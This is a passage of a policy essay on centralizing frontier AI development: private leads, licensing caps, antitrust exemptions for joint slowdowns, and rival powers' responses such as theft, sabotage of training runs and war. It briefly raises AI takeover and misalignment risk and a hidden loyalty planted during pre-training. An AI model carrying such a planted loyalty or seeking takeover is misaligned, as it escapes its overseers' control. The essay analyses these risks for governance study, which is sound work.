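The main safety argument for this form, as for any long lead, is that the developer would have time to stop and test. Yet a company might not know that it had a decisive lead, because its rivals also keep their best models to themselves. A pause would also lose the most ground near the end of development, when caution matters most. In the example of the rival two months behind, if the leader paused for one month at that stage, its advantage would fall from 30 times the rival's capability to about nine. Its shareholders would be paying for idle data centres, and its managers might tell themselves that the world was safer with them in front. No regulator could compare the company's caution with that of an equally capable competitor. A decisive lead therefore gives a company the opportunity to be careful but does not ensure that it will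 be, and the evidence that companies take such opportunities is limited to delays of weeks.

A private company with a decisive lead would probably lose its independence soon after officials understood what it had. In June 2026 officials acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, but that model was on sale and another company had found its flaw. Officials would have no such prompt to act if a company used its strongest model only for its own research, unless the law required it to report what it was running internally.

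If the government did notice, it could take over the company, which MacAskill and Hadshar expect it to do. The resulting US government project would lack the Board, protected auditors or foreign partners that a planned one might include, because officials would have had no time to arrange them. Officials might instead form a partnership and leave the managers in place. That would be easier but could be worse, since the President and the chief executive would then share an interest in the AI and have less reason to restrain each other. The company would remain both private and dominant only if the government noticed too late.

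Most of the danger in this form therefore comes from the government takeover or partnership that is likely to follow, and an assessor should judge that stage along with the company. Congress could reduce the danger by deciding in advance what companies must disclose about internal models, who may order a halt, and who would command the AI if the government stepped in.

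## Assessing licences that limit the number of developers

A company with a decisive lead has no competitors because none can catch up. A licensing cap would instead exclude competitors by law, though the government could allow two or three to remain. The evidence on caps comes from proposals, AI laws that stop short of a cap, antitrust calculations, and the 40 years in which the US government decided which airlines could fly which routes.

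### Open licences, costly standards and caps

An open licence goes to every company that meets the standard, while a cap excludes some qualified companies. A costly standard falls between the two, because any company may qualify but few can afford to. If testing, security and audits cost $2 billion a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while a start-up that had raised $1 billion couldn't cover the first year's costs.

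A costly standard and a cap on licences can leave the same number of companies in business, but a cap gives the regulator more discretion. Under a costly standard, the regulator must license any newcomer that raises enough money and passes the tests. A cap lets it choose among qualified applicants, so it can reward some and punish others.

The expense of training already limits the number of frontier developers. Belfield noted in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A cap near the current number of developers would therefore change little at first. It would matter most when a new company was about to catch up.

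### From threshold to revocation

A licensing system starts with a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a rule that increases scrutiny of anyone who exceeds a set value on some measure. The usual measure is the amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known values, 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the 2023 US order that Trump later revoked. A California bill, SB 1047, used a training cost of $100 million instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous.

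*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, bases its application procedure on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker and the FAA agree on requirements and tests for each one, the maker tests prototypes, and the FAA approves the design if it is satisfied with the results. An AI regulator could require approval before training as well as before release, because someone could steal a model before its release. Writing the requirements would be the hardest part, since nobody knows all the ways a new model could fail.

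Reviews also take time. The Food and Drug Administration takes six to ten months to review a new drug, about as long as American AI developers' lead over Chinese ones. A drug stays the same during its review, but the leading AI companies release new models every few months, so an AI regulator would need to do much of its testing during training.

Inspectors have to catch companies that falsify test results, use a model internally without permission, or release a different model from the one the regulator approved. *Certified Safe* treats enforcement as an unsolved research problem.

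Licences could expire unless the regulator renewed them, and the chips could enforce the expiry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that perform a fixed number of operations and then stop until an outside authority issues a new permit. This would require new hardware, and companies might forge permits. The system would also let the permit issuer shut down a company without going to court first.

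Finally, the regulator can revoke a licence or recall a product. In 2024 the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX until airlines had inspected the aircraft. Drug companies recall almost all unsafe drugs voluntarily, because selling them would ruin their reputation. *Certified Safe* argues that AI companies probably won't be as cautious and recommends giving the regulator the power to order recalls.

### Proposals since 2023

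In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop one. A development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They compared it with the special certificates for experimental aircraft and with the federal programme that registers and inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and would be justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm that other rules couldn't prevent.

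In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then proposed a licensing system that would require developers to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents, and would let officials audit applicants.

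The most prominent current licensing proposal is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Outside testers would check every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wants the law to limit the blocking power to these four risks and to protect against political favouritism.

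None of these proposals would set the number of developers. They describe licences open to any developer that qualifies or, in Amodei's case, approval of each model, though any of them could become a standard that is expensive to meet.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes, the Commission can order a model off the EU market |
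| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Registration, published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Disclosure of safety practices | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration before launch | Yes, by refusing registration |

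None of these laws caps the number of developers. China's rules come closest to a licence, because a public service can't legally launch without registration. But the authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Their review focuses heavily on political content, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only for its own research. New York's register only lists developers, who don't need the state's approval to join it.

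### One training project and several sellers

Davidson's shared-training variant would centralize only part of the work. One project would pre-train the large models, assess them for catastrophic risks, and do the further training needed for those tests and for building AI agents to help with its own research. The law would ban it from doing anything else, and outsiders would watch it closely. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

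Letting only one Western project scale up pre-training, while several companies sell products, would preserve competition over prices and products. The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use sales profits to lobby politicians. Several companies would still employ skilled people who knew the models well and might notice something wrong. Western companies also couldn't race one another to scale up pre-training.

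If a single project pre-trained the model that every company sells, a hidden loyalty planted during pre-training would reach all of them, and none would have an independent model for comparison. The project would also keep the research agents, which could do the most to extend its lead, and companies that complained about the project would depend on it for their next model. Davidson says more work is needed to find out whether anyone could limit the project's power.

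The split between pre-training and adaptation has also become harder to defend since he suggested it. Much of the improvement in models now comes from later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If the sellers did that work, they could race one another to build more capable agents from the same starting model. If the project did it, the sellers would compete on little except price and packaging.

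### Three companies on the concentration index

US antitrust agencies measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Five equal companies score 2,000 (5 × 20²), three score 3,333, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, and they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market is illegal. A cap that reduced five equal AI companies to three equal ones would add 1,333 points to a market that was already highly concentrated.

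The increase would be smaller if the companies differed in size. With market shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, the index starts at 2,950. If a cap removed the two smallest companies and their customers moved to the others in proportion to size, it would rise by 630 to 3,580. An assessor therefore needs to know the likely baseline market shares as well as the number of companies.

The index was designed for prices and doesn't measure most of what matters about political power. A company that sold nothing and used its best model only internally would have a share of zero. Three companies that all obeyed one president would score 3,333. Five sellers in the shared-training variant would score 2,000, even though all their models came from one project.

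A better test of political power is the chance that at least one company would refuse an improper order and still have AI comparable to that of the companies that obeyed. Suppose each company would independently refuse with probability 0.7, as in the earlier example of the President's orders.

| Number of companies | At least one refuses | At least one refuses, if fear for their licences cuts each one's probability to 0.3 |
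|---|---|---|
| Five | 99.8% | 83% |
| Three | 97.3% | 66% |
| One | 70% | 30% |

With these invented numbers, going from five companies to three lowers the figure by less than three points if the companies feel free to refuse. Fear of losing their licences lowers it by 17 points with five companies and 31 with three. A company that lost its licence for refusing would also lose its ability to train comparable models. How easily officials can revoke a licence may therefore matter more than whether there are three licences or five.

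### Forty years of airline route licences

From 1938, American airlines needed a federal certificate for each interstate route. The Civil Aeronautics Board issued a new certificate only if it decided that the public needed the service. The 16 main airlines already flying received their certificates automatically. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to join them and approved none. Mergers had reduced the 16 to ten by 1978. The Board did admit some smaller airlines after the Second World War, but mostly for local routes that fed the large ones.

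The Board also controlled fares between states, but it had no power over airlines that flew only within one state. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, about 340 miles, cost about $19, while a regulated flight from Boston to Washington, about 400 miles, cost about $42. California's good weather and the heavy traffic on the route account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

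Airline safety improved while route licences limited the number of US airlines. After 1978 Congress phased out those licences and new airlines entered, but fatal accidents per flight kept falling. A separate agency, now the FAA, had certified aircraft, pilots and airlines since 1958 and continued to do so. The improvement seems to have come from the safety standard, not from the limit on the number of airlines.

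Airlines are only one industry, and they had no prospect of the permanent advantage that an AI company might gain by being first. A cap could therefore reduce racing among AI developers, a problem airlines did not have. In the race model, going from five fully informed teams to three cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 53%.

But the airlines also competed in ways the Board didn't control. Because they couldn't cut fares, they added flights and improved their meals, and by the early 1970s their planes were flying about half empty. In 1971 the Board let American, TWA and United agree to reduce flights on some transcontinental routes. Three licensed AI companies would similarly probably keep racing if they could train as fast as they liked. A cap wouldn't add much safety without limits on pace, and the government could impose the same limits under an open licence.

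A cap has two advantages over an open licence. A regulator with too few experts to watch ten companies might be able to watch three, and there would be fewer copies of dangerous weights to guard.

### Capture, revocation and the threshold

Critics of AI licensing often call it regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could bear the costs of Amodei's proposals. It also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry, because nobody can recall a model that thousands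 of people have downloaded.

Most of the protected airlines opposed the end of route licences, which supports the critics. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They propose subsidies for smaller applicants, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. These remedies could work for an open licence or a costly standard, but they would do little under a cap, because a subsidy doesn't help a company when all the licences are taken.

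Congress could instead open the licences to competition every few years and award them to the safest applicants, which would reward caution. But a company without a licence couldn't train frontier models, so it would have no record of training them safely to support its application.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any AI regulator. According to Fortune (2026), he called the idea "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where people queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues while China had no such rules. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A cap on the number of developers would at least reduce the delays, because fewer companies could apply.

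A president could also use licences as a political weapon. In 1972 President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, several of his associates were among those who challenged the licences of its Florida stations. The company kept the licences after an expensive legal fight. Licensing would give officials a more direct tool than the export order and the Pentagon exclusion they used against Anthropic in 2026, because a company that lost its licence would have to stop its main work.

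Under US law, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it starts to revoke the licence. A company that applies for renewal in time keeps its licence until the agency decides. But the notice rule has an exception for public safety, which officials could invoke in almost any AI case. A licensing law could restrict the use of this exception by limiting emergency suspensions to a few weeks unless a judge approves a longer one. It should also list the grounds for revocation, which should not include a company's refusal to sell to the government.

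Training below the threshold is a problem for every kind of licence. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, a leading 2021 model with 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with seven billion parameters outperformed it on a test of general knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of a measure that went wrong, and recommends making any legal threshold easy to change.

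*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. It estimates how much computing researchers needed to develop the techniques behind two leading models. About half of the techniques could still have been developed under a cap as low as the computing used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

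Suppose better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 10^25 operations, without a licence. The regulator could lower the threshold, but that would bring in many more companies, and a cap would shut most of them out. Belfield would let the threshold rise so that it covers only a few frontier models. That is enough if the main danger lies in new abilities that nobody has had time to study, but not if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because unlicensed developers would reach that level a year or two later.

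### The companies' request for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the companies asked for something close to a cap on speed that they would run themselves. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations within hours. Companies later asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes as broad. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill before Amodei's essay.

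The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, which creates a legal problem for companies that want to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors solely to limit output, and judge others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A joint slowdown could fall into the automatic category, and a safety motive probably wouldn't save it. Labs would face less legal risk if they funded joint safety research and each set their own timetable.

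*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within days, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. They say a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

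Antitrust officials were unsympathetic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Guidance from 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks offers a template for reports of dangerous behaviour. But that guidance doesn't settle whether labs may agree on when to release models or how fast to improve them, and no guidance would stop private lawsuits.

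Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI industry's request for an antitrust waiver a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in Townhall that the White House accord should end the "dubious petition", but the accord covers evaluators and internal controls, not the pace of development. Debate on the question continued in mid-November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

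An exemption alone wouldn't keep anyone out. If the largest companies slowed down together, smaller ones could catch up, so the largest would soon have reason to ask for rules that bound everyone. An exemption combined with a cap would let a few protected companies agree on how fast to improve AI, much as the three airlines agreed on how many flights to offer.

Amodei himself calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace of development, because it also binds those unwilling to cooperate. Companies that followed a pace set by Congress wouldn't be making an agreement with one another, so they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption. Congress could make that pace a condition of a licence open to every qualified company and revocable under court supervision. Limiting the number of developers would then add safety mainly if the regulator had too few experts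 to monitor them all, and hiring more experts would harm competition less than a limit would.

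## Predicting how excluded great powers would respond

A licensing law or a merger binds only companies within one government's reach, and a consortium binds only its members' companies. China and other excluded powers would be free to react, and their reaction could undo the safety gained at home. No country has yet faced a foreign AGI project, so predictions rest on reasoning about incentives, a few historical cases, and China's behaviour under American pressure so far.

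### Seven possible responses

| Response | What makes it likely | Effect on the safety estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up its own project | It has chips, power and researchers, and fears the gap will become permanent | Shortens the lead and leaves everyone less time |
| Steal the weights | The project is far ahead and keeps its best models off the market | Erases the lead and adds a developer that may be less careful |
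| Sabotage the project | It can't catch up but can get into the project's networks or suppliers | Delays AGI, but could also corrupt safety tests |
| Cut supplies or blockade Taiwan | It controls something the project needs and would lose less itself | Delays AGI, with some risk of war |
| Threaten war | It has nuclear weapons and expects AGI to make them useless | Adds a small chance of a disaster that could outweigh the whole gain |
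| Form a rival bloc | Other countries resent their exclusion too | Adds a competitor, but also a check on the project |
| Bargain to join | It is behind, and trusts what the project offers | Could give everyone more time |

Excluded powers differ in which of these responses they can choose. China could choose any of them, because it has strong AI developers and refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so it would have to steal, sabotage, threaten or bargain. It has less chance than China of catching up, but its nuclear arsenal is as large as the American one, so it may be more tempted to make threats.

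Some of these responses already occur without a centralized project. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, and in 2025 Beijing restricted rare-earth exports during its trade dispute with Washington. An assessor should count against a proposal only the increase in such responses that it would cause.

A blockade of Taiwan would be the most damaging supply cut, because Taiwanese factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. American export controls already keep most of those chips from China, so a blockade would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

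### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals would not let one country pull decisively ahead in AI. It calls this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

If a rival built AI far beyond human ability, a state might lose the power to defend itself, so it would have to act before the rival finished. It wouldn't need an equal project, because sabotaging a training run is much easier than matching it. It could start by spying, then secretly degrade the AI, then openly attack the power supply or cooling, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. If both sides can do this, neither gains from an open bid for dominance, and both settle for a slower pace. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, whether or not any government has announced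 it.

A US government project with a mandate to win would be a bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to notice such a bid and act against it. To keep the threat of such action from turning into war, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence slows both sides, while a race speeds both up. Successful deterrence could therefore leave more time for safety work than merging labs would. It would also remove much of the reason to merge them, since a government that pooled its labs to gain a longer lead could not safely use that lead.

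### Seeing in time and staying limited

AI development gives no signal as clear as a missile launch, which radar and satellites can detect within minutes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's AI progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can photograph a data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether the chips are serving customers or automating AI research.

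False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival's project is close to a decisive advantage, and that the spies raise the alarm 80% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't. About seven alarms in ten would then be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a project that wasn't close to a decisive advantage, but a government that waited for certainty might act too late.

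*Refining MAIM*, by colleagues of Barnett and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the theory's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could deny a rival its progress. A developer can keep backups of its weights, and its researchers would remember the methods. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

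Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. States would be tempted to sabotage the leader anyway, so governments can only choose whether to add stabilizing measures. This is a fair answer to critics who would prefer a world without such threats, and MIRI agrees that states won't sit idle. It is a weaker answer to the problem that states may struggle to see how far a rival has progressed. Inspections would help, but a government willing to admit foreign inspectors might also be willing to sign an agreement that made sabotage unnecessary.

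Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. Barnett and Scher think a world of mutual threats is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, so security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign intelligence services. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to spy on or hack, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes. The strong security that advocates expect from a merged project would therefore reduce theft but make an attack more likely.

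Evidence from Iran suggests that sabotage can stay limited while it is hidden. Around 2009 and 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The worm delayed the programme without starting a war, but Iran replaced the machines. When Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States then joined, Iran fired missiles back and the fighting lasted 12 days. Neither episode shows what would happen between two countries with nuclear weapons.

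### Why racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would be a mistake for the United States to race, even if the assumptions of people who favor racing are correct. Those assumptions are that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

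If both are true, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence, above all because it could make their nuclear weapons useless. They might judge a limited attack less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid provoking one:

- Rivals don't understand the stakes, but then they aren't racing and the United States has no reason to.
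- Rivals don't know how close the project is, which is hard to arrange when it needs enormous supplies of power and chips.
- Rivals think they might win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

Theft creates a similar dilemma, because rivals can keep pace if they can steal the project's work but have more reason to attack if they can't. If the project did gain a decisive advantage, the other dangers would also be worse. Such an advantage would probably require extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the AI, and it would give the few people in charge the same superiority over their own country.

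Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

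That threshold depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a government would do better by racing even if it fully trusted its rival. Advocates of racing generally believe something close to this, because they think an American victory would be good for the world and expect to keep the AI under control.

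Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI, and a 20% chance that China will build such AI if the government holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. An agreement would change its decision only by reducing the risk from China to below 10%. They think inspectors could achieve this because a project to build such AI would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when the same companies use the same data centres to sell coding models and to automate their own research.

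*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to support a similar claim, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Evidence from people's behaviour is more limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly started military conflicts, although players risk much less than governments do.

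Both theories apply less strongly if AI progress is gradual, because rivals would have time to develop comparable systems. The theories' warnings matter most to someone who justifies a project by claiming that the winner will dominate the world.

### The bomb, the satellites and the rocket

Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of an urgent programme to build a Soviet bomb. It succeeded four years later, in August 1949. By most estimates, stolen designs saved it a year or two. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union mined its own and took more from East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

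American officials saw little of the Soviet bomb project. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The United States learned of the August 1949 test only when an aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. Satellites would make such a large surprise less likely today, but the case supports critics who doubt that rivals would see progress in time.

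Officials also discussed attacking first. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country that wasn't a firm ally. A major policy review in 1950 rejected preventive war, and President Truman publicly rejected it that September. Moral objections contributed to the decision, as did doubts about whether the available bombs could keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

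Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's early suggestion to threaten the Soviet Union, and discussions of a preventive strike in the early 1960s. The Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union in 1963 about stopping China's nuclear programme. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States thus accepted two hostile nuclear powers that it might have used force to prevent.

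That should lower an assessor's estimate of war, but not by much. The United States expected to keep its nuclear deterrent whatever China built, while AGI might leave its developer's rivals without one. In both cases the country considering an attack was the stronger one, but an excluded power would be the weaker one and would have more to lose by waiting.

The satellite cases were less dangerous. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, but Intelsat's weighted voting would have given it very little say. In November 1971 it and eight other socialist countries signed an agreement to set up Intersputnik, with one vote for each member. Intersputnik still had fewer than 20 members at the end of the 1980s, when Intelsat had more than 100, and Moscow joined Intelsat in 1991. A telephone network becomes more useful as more countries connect to it, which favoured the larger system, but a rival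 AI project doesn't need many members to be useful or dangerous.

Allies reacted too. France and West Germany built an experimental communications satellite called Symphonie but had no working rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if they didn't use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. France already wanted a European launcher, and its officials took this condition as proof that Europe needed one. European governments approved the Ariane rocket in 1973. It first flew in 1979 and launched an Intelsat satellite in 1983. An American AGI project that refused its allies access to its models could similarly push them to build their own.

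### China's labs and the chip controls

China has not publicly announced a plan to merge its AI developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and others compete to build the country's best models, and the government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan focused on spreading the use of AI, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Beijing could probably take control of its developers faster than Washington could, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work and no independent court would be likely to block an order. Any sign of an American government project might therefore prompt a Chinese one.

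Influential Chinese experts reject a slowdown. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports remarks from a Hong Kong forum in early December 2026. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could independently rewrite their own goals, which leaves a little room for agreement with Amodei's proposed limits on AI that improves itself.

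China has responded to chip controls mainly by trying to replace American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind, but he was defending his government's policy. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad as well as exports. Tighter controls make it harder for China to speed up in the next few years, which strengthens the case for a merger, but they also give China more reason to copy American models.

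China has also begun to organise other countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Countries excluded from a Western consortium would have a Chinese-led alternative.

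### The US-China dialogue

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York. Chip controls were not up for discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, the two governments announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Their statements, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the US statement calls the technology "super intelligence".

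The channel could help with a danger that the sabotage theory creates. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government could show that a break-in by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Gong likewise said the two sides needed to agree on definitions.

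Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At the same summit, Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the first dialogue took place in September and the next would be on 27 November. In early December, the status of the dialogue and the channel was still unclear, according to The Free Press Journal.

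So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which could make a misunderstanding less likely. Neither has accepted a limit on its AI development, and the Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. An assessor shouldn't count on such a treaty when comparing the four forms.

### How each form would change the response

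A US government project is the most likely to provoke a dangerous response. It would put the most capable AI under the commander of the American armed forces, and its advocates usually argue that America must win. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium under light regulation. If the project lowered misalignment risk from 12% to 10%, as in the earlier example, a four-percentage-point rise in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the gain for an assessor who considered such a war half as bad as an AI takeover.

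An international consortium would be riskier to attack, because a strike on data centres in several countries would antagonise all of them. But a consortium that included the United States and the main chip-equipment makers could cut China off from advanced chips more thoroughly than Washington can alone. It would probably provoke excluded powers less than a national project would if it stayed open to new members and published its limits on military use, but it might provoke them just as much if it looked like a military alliance.

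A single private company would draw less attention at first, and its weaker security would make theft the obvious response. Beijing would have little reason to treat the company as independent of Washington after the Commerce Department switched off Anthropic's models for foreigners in June 2026. The likely government takeover would be especially dangerous because rivals would discover a national project and its decisive lead at the same time.

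Capping the number of licensed developers is the least provocative form of centralization if the licences limit the pace of development and the government doesn't command the companies. The main drawback is that China might use the slowdown to catch up. Foreign inspectors could monitor three developers more easily than ten, so the cap could later become part of an international agreement.

### Whether offers to non-members would help

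MacAskill's consortium would offer shares, cheap access to its models and a promise not to violate their sovereignty to countries that respect its rules. The shares would mean little to China, which would receive about 1% of the equity under his formula. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat because it would have had a similarly small role. Access to the models is worth more, but the consortium could withdraw it at any time.

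Guarantees of security matter most, but their value depends on whether the excluded power believes them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an excluded power scores its present position at 100 and expects a 50% chance that the project will dominate the world. It scores life under that domination at 20, or at 60 if the project keeps its promises. It scores attacking now, including the risks, at 70. Without a guarantee, waiting is worth 60, so it attacks. With a guarantee it fully trusted, waiting would be worth 80. It would hold back only if it thought the project was more than 50% likely to keep its promises, so even a generous offer can fail if the excluded power doubts it.

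Promises from a project that expects to become unbeatable are hard to believe, so the useful ones are those an excluded power could enforce itself. That power could have inspectors inside the data centres, or hold enough chips on its own soil to resume development if the project broke its word. Those chips would also help it race, so the offer would reduce the project's lead. The United States is instead tightening chip controls, and some of its restrictions have applied even to allies. Excluded powers would have very little trust in an American promise made now.

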